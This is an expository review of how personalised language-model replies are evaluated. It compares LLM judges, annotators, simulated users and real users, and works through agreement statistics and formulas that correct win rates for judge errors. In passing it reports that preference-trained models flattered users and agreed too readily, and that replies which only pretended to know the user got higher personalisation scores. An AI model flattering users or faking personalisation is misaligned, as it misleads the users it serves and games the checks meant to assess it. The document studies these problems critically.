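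General quality can still affect the grades, because each one measures how good the reply is for the user. A judge that favours fluent text can raise all the grades together, and no random signs cancel the effect. *PrefDisco* reduces the problem by comparing each model with itself. The model answers once with no information about the user, once after asking the user questions, and once with the full list of preferences. A large model then gains no advantage just from writing better than a small one.

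In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task (29%), replies written after questioning the user fitted that user worse than generic replies. Some of these failures were small enough to be due to chance, but others were substantial. The models had five turns but asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. *PrefDisco* reports accuracy separately. It fell from 65.2% for generic replies to 60.1% after questioning, a loss that a combined score could have hidden.

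*PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) deliberately combines quality and personalisation in a single score. A language model first lists what any good answer to the question needs, such as accuracy and completeness. It then reorders the list for the user, adds anything missing, such as the user's dislike of fish, and scores the answer against the new list. On 200 questions with four candidate answers each, this method picked the answer that suited the user 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The score is useful for choosing which answer to send, but less useful for finding out whether a method personalises, because a better general answer also raises it.

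*ExPerT* (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025) compares a generated text with one the user wrote. A language model breaks both texts into small points, matches them, and checks separately whether the content and the writing style agree. The user's text gives the judge a concrete reference, and the method works well when the model writes an email or a review in the user's name. It can't be used to judge a tutor, because a student who wants a lesson on photosynthesis has never written one to compare with.

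## Judges compared with outside annotators

Most personalised conversations have no answer key, so researchers usually test a judge by asking people to make the same comparisons. Most of these people are outside annotators, who read a description of the user and decide which reply would suit that user better. Some studies find that judges and annotators agree on nine comparisons in ten, while others find only a weak relationship.

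### A judge with 90% agreement

Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild*, report one of the best results for a judge. They built user profiles from posts on the social network Bluesky, trained small models on replies tailored to those profiles, and tested the models on URS Bench, an existing collection of questions to chatbots. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, saw a user profile and scored each reply from 1 to 10.

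Nine computer science graduate students also compared pairs of replies from two of the models. They saw a profile with each pair and picked the more personalised and useful reply, giving 419 verdicts. The judge agreed with the majority on 90.14% of the pairs.

Several people judged each pair, so there were far fewer than 419 pairs. If every pair had at least two votes, 90.14% must be either 64 of 71 pairs or 128 of 142. The 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points with 71 pairs and five with 142.

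The human check was especially useful because the judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also written the replies that the models were trained on. If it had favoured the trained models just because their writing resembled its own, it should have disagreed with people more often. A judge from the Qwen family ranked the models in almost the same order, though its scores differed by about a point.

The comparisons may have been fairly easy, though. Training raised one model's average score from 5.59 to 7.27 and the other's from 6.64 to 7.46, so a reply written after training would often have been clearly better than one written before it.

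### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who both guess will still agree on about half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the URS Bench study, $p_o$ was 0.901 and $p_e$ was about 0.504, so kappa was (0.901 − 0.504)/(1 − 0.504), or 0.80.

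Kappa is most useful when one model wins nearly every comparison. CURIO's Acc tutor beat the baseline 92% of the time. If people also preferred Acc 92% of the time, but their choices were unrelated to the judge's, they would still agree with the judge on about 85% of the pairs. With that much agreement expected by chance, an observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.32.

### What removing ties does

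In *Mem-PAL*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a memory system that lets an assistant use months of a user's past activity. They used synthetic users to compare this assistant with one that saw only the current session. Two students judged 80 pairs of dialogues, with instructions similar to those given to the automated judge, GPT-4 Turbo.

| Question | Rater | Memory system wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate without ties |
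|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who understood the user's needs better? | Judge | 45 | 4 | 31 | 59% |
| | People | 31 | 26 | 23 | 57% |
| Who understood the user's preferences better? | Judge | 44 | 1 | 35 | 56% |
| | People | 41 | 11 | 28 | 59% |

The judge recorded few ties because it scored each dialogue six times, and only identical averages counted as a tie. Some of the human ties may be disagreements, since two people who pick opposite winners have no majority.

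After removing ties, Huang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.54 for needs and 0.62 for preferences, which correspond to agreement on roughly 77% and 81% of the remaining pairs. The judge and the annotators picked different winners on about one pair in five, but their win rates are within four points of each other because the disagreements went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

A kappa of 0.54 is commonly labelled "moderate" and 0.62 "substantial". With only about 50 pairs left for the first question, the margin of error on 0.54 is more than 0.2, so the difference in labels doesn't mean much.

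Removing ties changes kappa in two ways. It raises the agreement expected by chance, because there are two possible answers instead of three, and it removes the pairs on which one rater named a winner and the other didn't. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* shows the combined effect in a test with 175 pairs of dialogues and two annotators per pair.

 

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) used two judges and reports their average agreement with people, as well as the agreement between annotators.

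| Raters | Agreement with ties | Kappa | Agreement without ties | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and annotator | 59.0% | 0.337 | 76.3% | 0.525 |
| Two annotators | 47.4% | 0.189 | 65.1% | 0.304 |

For the judges, chance agreement rose from about 38% to 50% without the ties, but observed agreement rose even more, so kappa went up.

The higher kappa covers only pairs where both raters saw a difference. A win-rate table with forced choices also includes pairs that people would call equal. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people rated 39 of 96 pairs of conversations as equally good. If 40% of the pairs in a table are equal and the judge picks the personalised reply in 70% of those, the win rate is eight points higher than it would be with an even split. This increase wouldn't show up in a kappa calculated without ties.

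### Personalised replies that people didn't prefer

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found much weaker agreement. They had a language model extract facts about each user from real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Five models then answered new prompts using the facts that most annotators considered relevant.

The three annotators were paid crowdworkers who judged on behalf of the WildChat users. They saw a user's facts, a prompt and two replies, one personalised and one generic. For each relevant fact, they rated their preference given that fact, from 1 (strongly prefer the generic reply) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). Each annotator gave 367 ratings, for a total of 1,101.

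The annotators had little information about the users. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, so one "user" may be several people sharing a connection. The prompts came from a different dataset, so the users had never asked these questions. The study therefore measures whether strangers think a reply suits a list of facts about a user, and the users might have disagreed.

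People rated the personalised reply no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. This includes neutral ratings, so it doesn't mean that the generic reply won most of the time. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation. All five judges gave higher averages:

| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
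| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Llama overrated personalisation the most but also had the highest correlation with people. A correlation measures how similarly a judge and people rank replies. If the judge adds a point to every score, the correlation stays the same, but the win rate can rise because the extra point can turn a neutral rating or a narrow loss into a win. Researchers validating a win-rate table therefore need to compare the judge's win rates with people's, as well as check the correlation.

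Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judges are unreliable substitutes for people. The judges' correlations with the annotators are low, but the annotators' correlations with one another also averaged only 0.325. A fourth annotator who agreed with the others to the same extent would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the three. The best judges were not far below that, at 0.36 to 0.38. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the annotators had in common would reach only about 0.77.

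Disagreement between people doesn't always explain a judge's low correlation with their ratings. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) had eight people and a Gemini judge rate personalised travel plans on three criteria. Individual raters were inconsistent, but the average of all eight had a reliability of 0.80 to 0.88, where 1 means no random error. The judge's correlation with that average was only 0.45 to 0.53. Correcting for the remaining noise in the human ratings would raise it to about 0.57 at most, so the judge was either inconsistent or responding to different things from the human raters.

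### Judges that reward mentions of the user

A reply can mention a fact about the user without using it. For example, it might begin "Given your interest in machine learning..." and then give the same advice anyone would get. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 identify replies that explicitly mentioned a relevant fact, then compared those replies' ratings with the ratings of the others.

People's ratings of replies with and without explicit mentions of the user differed by only 0.03 points on the five-point scale. Several of the open-weight judges rated replies with explicit mentions significantly higher. GPT-5.4 was close to neutral, at −0.07, and Claude rated them 0.39 points lower. So a judge's bias can go in either direction, and two judges may disagree about a personalisation method just because it makes the model mention the user more often.

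Models that mentioned user facts more often in their own replies also tended to reward such mentions more when judging. The rank correlation was 0.90 across only five models. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04, which appears to come from an approximation that works poorly for such a small sample. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 10 of these give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.08. The pattern is plausible, since judges often favour text like their own, but it needs testing with more models.

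The comparison also doesn't prove that the mentions caused the higher ratings, because replies that mention the user may differ in other ways. A better test would add or remove only the opening phrase and ask the judge again. In the APM experiment, replies that only pretended to know the user got higher personalisation scores, which also suggests that such mentions raise ratings.

Judges may favour these replies partly because they treat too many facts as relevant. In an earlier stage of the study, people and models classified whether a fact about the user should affect the reply to a prompt. People labelled the fact relevant about 20% of the time, and the models did so 40% to 60% of the time. One small model labelled a user's creativity relevant to a factual question about music theory. After training on the annotators' decisions, it labelled the same fact irrelevant.

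The judge models agreed with one another more than with people. The average kappa was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people and 0.30 between a model and a person. Adding more judge models would therefore have done little to bring the results closer to human opinion.

### Why the studies disagree

The size of the difference between the replies probably explains part of the disagreement. Training had improved the URS Bench models substantially, while people in the WildChat study saw little difference on average between personalised and generic replies. The order-swap tests showed that judges have more trouble with close pairs. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, agreement with people on pairs without ties rose from 76.3% to 83.2% for those on which the two judges agreed, perhaps because those pairs were easier.

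Measured agreement also depends on how researchers combine human verdicts. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time and each annotator is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The judge will agree with a single annotator on 74% of pairs but with the majority of three on 82%, because a majority vote removes some of the annotators' mistakes. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo used a majority vote, while *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* compared the judges with individual annotators.

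This also explains how a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other, as in the second table above. If the annotators' errors were independent, their 65.1% agreement would mean that each was right about 77% of the time. The judges' 76.3% agreement with them would imply that the judges were right about 98% of the time. I wouldn't take that number literally, since judges and people can share the same biases, but the calculation shows that modest agreement with individual annotators doesn't prove that a judge is bad.

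Detailed instructions can increase agreement too. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), six annotators used the same guidelines and scoring criteria as the judge to check for problems such as irrelevant personalisation and flattery. Each annotator agreed with the judge on 71% to 97% of cases, depending on the problem. These are raw percentages, so some of the agreement may be due to chance.

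People and judges can disagree even when they have the same instructions. In the WildChat study, both were asked which reply they preferred, and they still disagreed. That question leaves more room for taste than a checklist does. High agreement on a detailed checklist shows that people and the judge can apply the same rules, but users may care about things that aren't on the list.

Real user data doesn't necessarily lower agreement. The URS Bench study, whose profiles came from real social media posts, had higher agreement than any other study, including Mem-PAL, which used synthetic users. The studies differ in too many other ways to show what effect the profiles had. To find out, researchers would have to change only the profiles and keep the judge, instructions and models the same.

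Outside annotators may also find the task too hard. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, they had to compare long answers to programming questions from someone else's point of view. They described the work as "difficult" and "exhaustive", and several admitted to skimming. On personalised prompts, two annotators agreed only 40% of the time on average. That figure comes from just 24 items, but it suggests that a judge that disagrees with an annotator isn't always wrong.

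### Correcting a win rate for judge errors

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can estimate what the win rate would have been without the errors. In the simplest case, the judge picks the reply that people prefer with the same probability a on every comparison. Model A then gets a win either because people prefer it and the judge is right, or because they prefer B and the judge is wrong:

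observed rate = a × true rate + (1 − a) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - (1-a)}{2a-1}$$

The table applies this formula to three of the CURIO tutors' personalisation win rates over the baseline. The two values of a are only examples.

| Tutor | Observed | Corrected, a = 0.90 | Corrected, a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAcc | 57.28% | 59% | 65% |
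| DiffLogAcc | 75.95% | 82% | 102% |
| Acc | 92.09% | 103% | 134% |

Errors of this kind pull win rates towards 50%, so the correction moves them further from 50%. It can't change which model is ahead, and it doesn't make a lead more significant, because the margin of error grows by the same factor as the lead. With a = 0.75, DiffAcc's corrected win rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 11 points, twice that of the observed rate. If the researchers had estimated a from 100 human labels, the margin would be about 12 points.

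A true win rate can't exceed 100%, so either some of the table's assumptions are wrong or the observed rates are too high by chance. A judge that is right 90% of the time can't produce an expected win rate above 90%, even if people always prefer the same model. Acc's 92.09% is 1.2 standard errors above that limit, so chance could explain it.

Acc's 316 wins out of 316 against InfoGain are much stronger evidence, because they put Gemini's error rate on that pair at about 1% or less. Gemini was very likely not that accurate on every pair of tutors, so its accuracy on Acc and InfoGain would be a poor guide to how accurately it compared DiffAcc with the baseline.

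The formula also assumes that the judge is equally likely to make a mistake in either direction. A judge that rewards mentions of the user violates this assumption. Suppose people prefer the personalised reply in 45% of comparisons, and the judge agrees with them on 95% of those but on only 60% of the comparisons where they prefer the generic reply. The judge will then report a win rate of about 65% for the personalised model, even though people prefer the generic reply 55% of the time.

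The simple formula makes this result worse. The judge is right on about 76% of all comparisons, and using that as a gives a corrected win rate of 79%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general formula, originally developed for medical screening tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $q_1$ is the judge's accuracy when people prefer model A, and $q_0$ is its accuracy when they prefer model B. With $q_1$ = 0.95 and $q_0$ = 0.60, the formula recovers 45% from the observed 65%.

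### Using a small sample of human verdicts

Researchers can estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ by having people judge some of the comparisons. Lee and colleagues tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. They estimated the error rates from a random 10% of the votes and used those rates to correct the win rates of six models on the other 90%. The correction reduced the bias for all six. The 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time.

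Researchers can instead calculate the win rate from the human verdicts alone. If the judge is equally accurate whichever model people prefer, the correction gives a more precise result than the human verdicts alone only when the judge is more than about 85% accurate, even with unlimited judge verdicts. A judge with 90% accuracy helps only if the true win rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which was easier to judge.

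Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the human win rate and uses the judge's verdicts to adjust it. Suppose a judge compares two models 2,000 times and prefers A in 57% of the comparisons. People judge a random 100 of these and prefer A in 64, while the judge prefers A in 60 of the same 100. The judge's rate for A is three points higher on the sample than on the full set, which suggests that the sample slightly favours A. The method therefore subtracts three points from the human rate of 64%, giving an estimate of 61%. If people and the judge disagreed on 16 of the 100, the margin of error is about eight points, compared with nine for the human verdicts alone.

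The gain is small, but the method works even if the judge is biased. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Both versions need a sample that resembles the full set of comparisons, which researchers can get by choosing it at random rather than taking only the clearest cases or one type of user.

Measuring a judge's accuracy once and using the result for every model saves money but can give badly wrong results, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges marked biology answers from a Gemma model and a Qwen model as correct or incorrect. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers.

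| Method | Mistral judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate sample for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Positive numbers mean the Gemma model did better. Without a correction, both judges ranked the wrong model ahead. Assuming the same error rates for both models roughly doubled or tripled that apparent lead, and the confidence intervals still excluded the correct answer. PPI++ with separate samples ranked the right model ahead but exaggerated the difference.

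The judges in this test marked single answers, but Fiedler notes that win rates have the same kind of bias. He recommends that researchers report a judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when the rates differ or the judge is poor. In a win-rate table, the error rates may differ for every pair of models. One hundred human verdicts for each of CURIO's 21 pairs would total 2,100, or 4,200 with a separate sample for each type of student. Checking only the comparisons that support the main conclusions, such as those with the baseline, would require fewer verdicts.

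These corrections treat the outside annotators' verdicts as correct. If the annotators misunderstand what a user wants, the corrected win rate will contain the same mistake, and a larger sample will only make the estimate of the annotators' opinion more precise.

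## Judges and simulated users compared with real users

An outside annotator knows a user only from a description, which may leave out what matters. A student's profile might mention that she likes football, but not that she is tired of teachers who turn every lesson into football. An annotator and a judge who read the profile will probably agree that the football lesson suits her, but she will disagree. The 90.14% agreement that Li, Zhong and Kamalloo found has this limitation, because the graduate students in their study judged on behalf of other people.

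The user is the authority on whether a reply suits them, but a win rate can differ from the user's verdict for two reasons. The judge may be wrong about what the user wants. The simulated user may also behave unlike a real one, in which case the judge evaluates a conversation that a real user would never have had.

### Predicting a person's own choice

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested the first problem. They gave a judge a persona, meaning a description of a real person, and asked which of two responses that person would prefer. They then compared the judge's answer with what the person had actually chosen or said. These are the results for GPT-4, the best of their four judges:

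| Dataset | What the judge predicted | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | The response that reflects the persona | 94.6% |
| PRISM | The chatbot reply the person preferred | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | The person's answer to a survey question | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | The person's response to a news article | 59.1% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The Reddit task is close to reading comprehension, since one response openly matches the persona. PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, is the most similar to a win-rate test.

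The persona contributed little even to GPT-4's 72.8% accuracy on PRISM. In a separate test by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4 was right on 723 of 995 pairs when told only the person's religion, and on 720 of 991 when given the full persona. Both come to 72.7%, so GPT-4 was apparently picking the reply that most people would prefer. On the survey questions, however, the full persona raised accuracy from 59% to 63%.

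Dong and colleagues also had outside annotators predict the answers to 300 of the survey questions. The majority vote of three annotators was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the people researchers often use to check judges, but both performed poorly. A judge that matched these annotators perfectly would still be wrong about the user more than a third of the time. If its errors were equally likely in both directions, a true win rate of 80% would appear as about 58%.

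Letting the judge express low confidence helped identify its more accurate answers. GPT-4 rated its certainty from 1 to 100, and Dong and colleagues counted ratings of 80 or more as confident. Its confident answers were right 90% of the time on PRISM and 80% on the survey questions, compared with 70% and 60% for the rest. On the 300 questions that the annotators also answered, GPT-4 was right on 38 of its 48 confident answers and the annotators on 30 of their 42. That gap of eight percentage points has a margin of error of about 18, so it doesn't show that the judge was more accurate.

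Keeping only the pairs on which GPT-4 was confident improves accuracy but discards most of the data. GPT-4 was confident on only 12% of the PRISM pairs, so keeping only those would nearly triple the standard error of the win rate. The pairs kept might also be ones where one reply is plainly better for everybody. GPT-4 was right on 88% of its confident PRISM answers even when it knew only the person's religion.

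A judge may do better with examples of a person's past choices than with a description of the person. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies and could also answer "neutral". They showed a judge up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgements and asked it to predict new ones. The best set-up was 9.9 points more accurate than the same judge without examples. The largest gains came from adding the annotators' spoken explanations of their choices. Adding records of how they had clicked through the task often made the predictions worse.

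The 9.9-point gain is the best result from many combinations of models and examples, so a typical gain would be smaller. People who often disagreed with the consensus were also harder to predict, and such users tend to benefit most from personalisation.

### What users of a research tool disliked

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a personalised research assistant and describe its evaluation in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. The assistant infers a profile from papers the user selected. When the user asks a question, it suggests actions, such as adding a section on evaluation metrics. Some suggestions draw on the profile and others are generic. The assistant then writes a report that follows the actions the user approves.

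A Gemini judge that saw the profile preferred the personalised suggestions to the generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, depending on which model had written them. One of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 93.3% of it. By the usual standards, that agreement validates the judge and the win rates are a strong result.

Five people who tried an early version liked about 60% of the suggestions of either kind, but that is a very small sample, and Balepur and colleagues changed the tool afterwards. The users' ratings also needn't conflict with the judge's, because the judge decided which suggestions matched the profile, while the users decided which ones they wanted for the question at hand. For example, someone who has spent years on one method may ask a question because they want to read about something else.

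Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the tool with their own papers and questions. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they saw. From their other reactions, the researchers identified nine common problems that the automated tests had missed. Some profiles exaggerated what a person knew or mistook one paper's position for the person's general view. Suggested actions were often too narrow or strayed from the question, and reports were too vague. Users also rejected some accurate profile entries because they were unimportant to them, which only the users could have known.

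The tests did give fair warning that personalisation could pull the tool off topic, although a win rate for fit with the profile couldn't show this. The judge also checked whether suggestions contradicted the user's question, and found that 16% to 28% of the personalised ones did, compared with 7% to 11% of the generic ones.

Balepur and colleagues next tested whether judges could find the problems when asked about them directly. For each problem, they matched every output a user had disliked with two that the same user had liked. Four judges saw the context, a definition of the problem and six examples, and predicted whether the user would be satisfied. None did significantly better than always answering "satisfied", which is right two times out of three.

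The researchers used ordinary models and didn't tune them for this task, which is the obvious objection. They acknowledge this and suggest training a judge on more data from real users. They did try three examples, no examples and a simpler question, but none of these helped much.

Accuracy can also understate how useful a judge is for comparing pairs. Suppose a judge correctly flags 60% of the disliked outputs, which make up one third of the items, and wrongly flags 30% of the liked ones. It is right on 60% of the disliked outputs and 70% of the liked ones, so its overall accuracy is 66.7%, the same as always answering "satisfied". But if it compared a liked output with a disliked one, and tossed a coin when it had flagged both or neither, it would pick the liked one 65% of the time. The experiment shows that these judges were poor at predicting satisfaction, but their judgments may still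 have been of some use for comparing pairs.

Few researchers collect the data that would settle such questions. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, and found that only two included a study with real users.

### The same method with simulated and real users

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) report both kinds of win rate for one method. They trained a small Llama model on the choices of many simulated users, so that it could adapt to a new user from a few of that person's choices. They then compared its answers to everyday questions with those of the original model.

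| Who the answers were for | Who chose | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | GPT-4o, given the user's description | 82.6% |
| 50 real people | The people themselves | 68.2% |

(The abstract gives 87% and 70%, but the 87% is an average over three tasks, and real people tested only one of them.)

The method clearly worked for real people, but its win rate with them was 14 points lower than with simulated users, a far larger gap than chance would explain. Each person compared 11 pairs of answers, and the 550 comparisons give a 95% margin of error of about four points, or somewhat more if the method suited some people better than others.

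Some of the gap comes from how Singh and colleagues created the simulated users. When a description didn't settle which of two answers its user would prefer, a language model picked one at random and added a detail to the description that justified the choice. Repeated verdicts for the same user and pair of answers were about as mixed as a 66–34 split before this step and a 97–3 split after it. Real people often have weak or undecided preferences, and a model can't reliably win comparisons where they do.

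The model had also been trained on an automated judge's preferences, assigned by much the same procedure as in the test. Both the training data and the simulated test excluded pairs where the judge's verdict depended on the order of the answers. If 20% of the test pairs had been excluded for this reason, counting each as half a win would have lowered the win rate from 82.6% to about 76%. In the human study, the researchers also made the original model's answers match the new model's in length and format. The 14-point gap therefore reflects several differences between the two tests and can't be used as a standard correction for other studies.

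*PRISM-X* is a closer comparison because each simulated user had a real counterpart. It brought back 530 people from the PRISM study, and each talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a generic Llama model, and another was given a description of the user in its prompt. The third was trained on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants, and the fourth on the same preferences with an adjustment for each individual. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, based on their profile, and ranked the same four models.

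In aggregate, the simulated users ranked the models in the same order as the real participants did, and the models' estimated strengths were almost the same. They matched individual people's rankings much less closely. The last column below converts the published rank correlations into the share of model pairs that each ranking put in the same order as the person's own.

| Source of the ranking | Named the person's favourite | Pairs in the same order |
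|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| Random order | 25% | 50% |

The first row compares two answers that a person gave within minutes of each other, so it is a generous estimate of how consistent people are. GPT-4o still scored far below it when reading exactly the same conversations, a loss that comes from judging. When GPT-4o had to hold the conversations itself, its advantage over guessing fell from 11 points to about six, mainly because it also had to simulate the user.

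The average can be right while the individual predictions are poor because errors about individuals partly cancel out, and because people and GPT-4o share some general tastes, such as a preference for longer and more specific replies. A simulated test could therefore rank models correctly without measuring how well any of them adapts to individuals. Adapting to individuals made little difference here anyway. Based on participants' choices after the opening message, the individually adjusted model would beat the generic one about 59% of the time, but would beat the model trained on pooled preferences only about 53% of the time. When GPT-4o read the participants' own conversations, it wrongly ranked the pooled model above the individually adjusted one.

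GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might predict individuals better, but no model, however capable, can recover a preference that the profile doesn't contain.

### What a user's own verdict measures

Real users are the right judges of what suits them, but they can't necessarily tell whether a model has adapted to them. Participants in *PRISM-X* picked both their favourite reply and the one that felt most personalised. They chose the same reply for both in 79.4% of trials, and the four models came out in the same order on both questions. The model trained on pooled preferences had no information about the individual user, yet it felt more personalised than the model with the user's description in its prompt. Users seem to have the same difficulty as automated judges in separating personalisation from general quality.

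People may also like replies that aren't good for them. After controlling for length, the researchers found that participants gave higher ratings to replies that flattered them or agreed with them too readily. Both models trained on people's preferences were more prone to such replies than the other two models. In tutoring, a student might prefer the easier lesson, so a researcher studying whether personalisation improves learning would have to test what students learned.

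### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated student who readily states a preference and praises every lesson gives the judge easy evidence. Several recent studies, mostly of customer service, measured how common such behaviour is. In the largest, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers. These customers wanted to change a flight or return a purchase, and the same AI agent served all of them.

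The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real customers and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated ones. Real customers often wrote very short messages and left out details, while simulated customers tended to supply everything at once. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. People were also more likely to complain when something went wrong. GPT-5.1, which rated the conversations, rated the agent as much more humanlike than the real customers did.

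The people were also playing a role, so real customers might differ even more. Neither a better model nor a better prompt is a simple solution. Models with greater general ability weren't reliably more realistic simulators. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues told a model how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

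*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The simulated customers were also worse substitutes for some groups of people, particularly speakers of Indian English and African American English.

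Some simulated users can't behave like dissatisfied people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the customers in this benchmark can't give up on their goal, because the instructions fix it in advance. A real student who gets bored, by contrast, can stop answering. Simulated students may also know too much, a problem that *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) lists among the findings of earlier work. A simulated student that already understands photosynthesis will follow even a muddled explanation of it.

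Other studies are more favourable to simulation. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators distinguished real users' conversations from simulated ones 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged 75% of the real conversations and 72% of the simulated ones to be real. But these percentages appear to come from only 32 judgements of each kind, so the true difference could be more than 20 points. A simulated user can also sound human but prefer a different lesson from the person it represents.

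*Ψ-Bench* (2026) built simulated users from profiles that participants had written about themselves. A model then tried to persuade the participants and their simulated versions, and scored similarly with both. An automated judge gave all the scores, so the experiment supports using simulated conversations in place of real ones but doesn't test the judge.

Similar averages can hide differences between users too. *DiPS* (2026) compared three methods of persuading residents to evacuate, first with simulated residents and then with people playing the same characters. Overall success rates were similar, but for two of the characters, the simpler methods worked well in simulation, while people playing those characters were much easier to persuade with the new personalised method.

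### When a cooperative student changes the win rate

Simulated students can distort comparisons between tutors because their cooperation may help one tutor more than another. Suppose tutor A asks students how they like to learn and tutor B never does. A student mentions the preference unprompted with probability v. If the student doesn't mention it, they answer A's question clearly with probability c. Both tutors adapt perfectly once they know the preference. The judge picks the adapted lesson if only one is adapted, and otherwise tosses a coin.

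Tutor B learns the preference with probability v, and tutor A with probability v + (1 − v)c. A's win rate is 50% plus half the difference between these probabilities:

$$\text{A's win rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-v)\,c}{2}$$

| Student | Mentions the preference unprompted (v) | Answers clearly if asked (c) | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 10% | 50% | 73% |
| Answers every question well | 10% | 95% | 93% |
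| Volunteers everything | 80% | 95% | 60% |

If real students are like those in the first row, simulating students who answer every question well inflates A's advantage by 20 points. Simulating students who volunteer everything shrinks the advantage to less than half its real size, because B no longer needs to ask. The judge makes no avoidable mistake in any of these cases, so a better judge wouldn't correct the win rate. Researchers can't assume that simulated users always overstate a personalisation method's advantage, and should report how often their simulated students reveal a preference before the tutor asks.

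A simulated student's praise can also make a real difference between two lessons look smaller. If the student thanks both tutors warmly, the judge may conclude that both lessons suited the student. Wan and colleagues told their judge the student's true preference, which should limit this effect. A researcher could measure the effect by removing the student's compliments from the transcripts and judging the lessons again.

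Cooperative students can also affect training. The entropy-trained tutors in the CURIO study could push every student towards hands-on activities because the simulated students went along with it. A real student who wanted a story might have objected or stopped replying. That might have left the user model less certain, and the strategy might then have earned less reward. But real students who politely went along with the tutor could have produced the same result.

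Wan and colleagues leave evaluation with real people to future work, but testing their main claim wouldn't require many students. DiffLogAcc won 76% of comparisons with the baseline. If that rate fell by 14 points with real students, the same drop as FSPO's, a study of about 135 students who each compared one pair of lessons would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Acc won 92%, so about 25 students would be enough if its rate fell by the same amount.

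The harder problem is that whichever tutor explains a topic such as photosynthesis second has a student who has already heard about it. *PRISM-X* avoided this by having people talk to all four models side by side, which is practical for a short chat but not for a lesson. Researchers could randomise which tutor goes first, or give each student two topics of similar difficulty and vary which tutor teaches which topic. They could also assign each student to only one tutor and compare ratings or test scores, but they would need more students because they could no longer compare both tutors on the same student.
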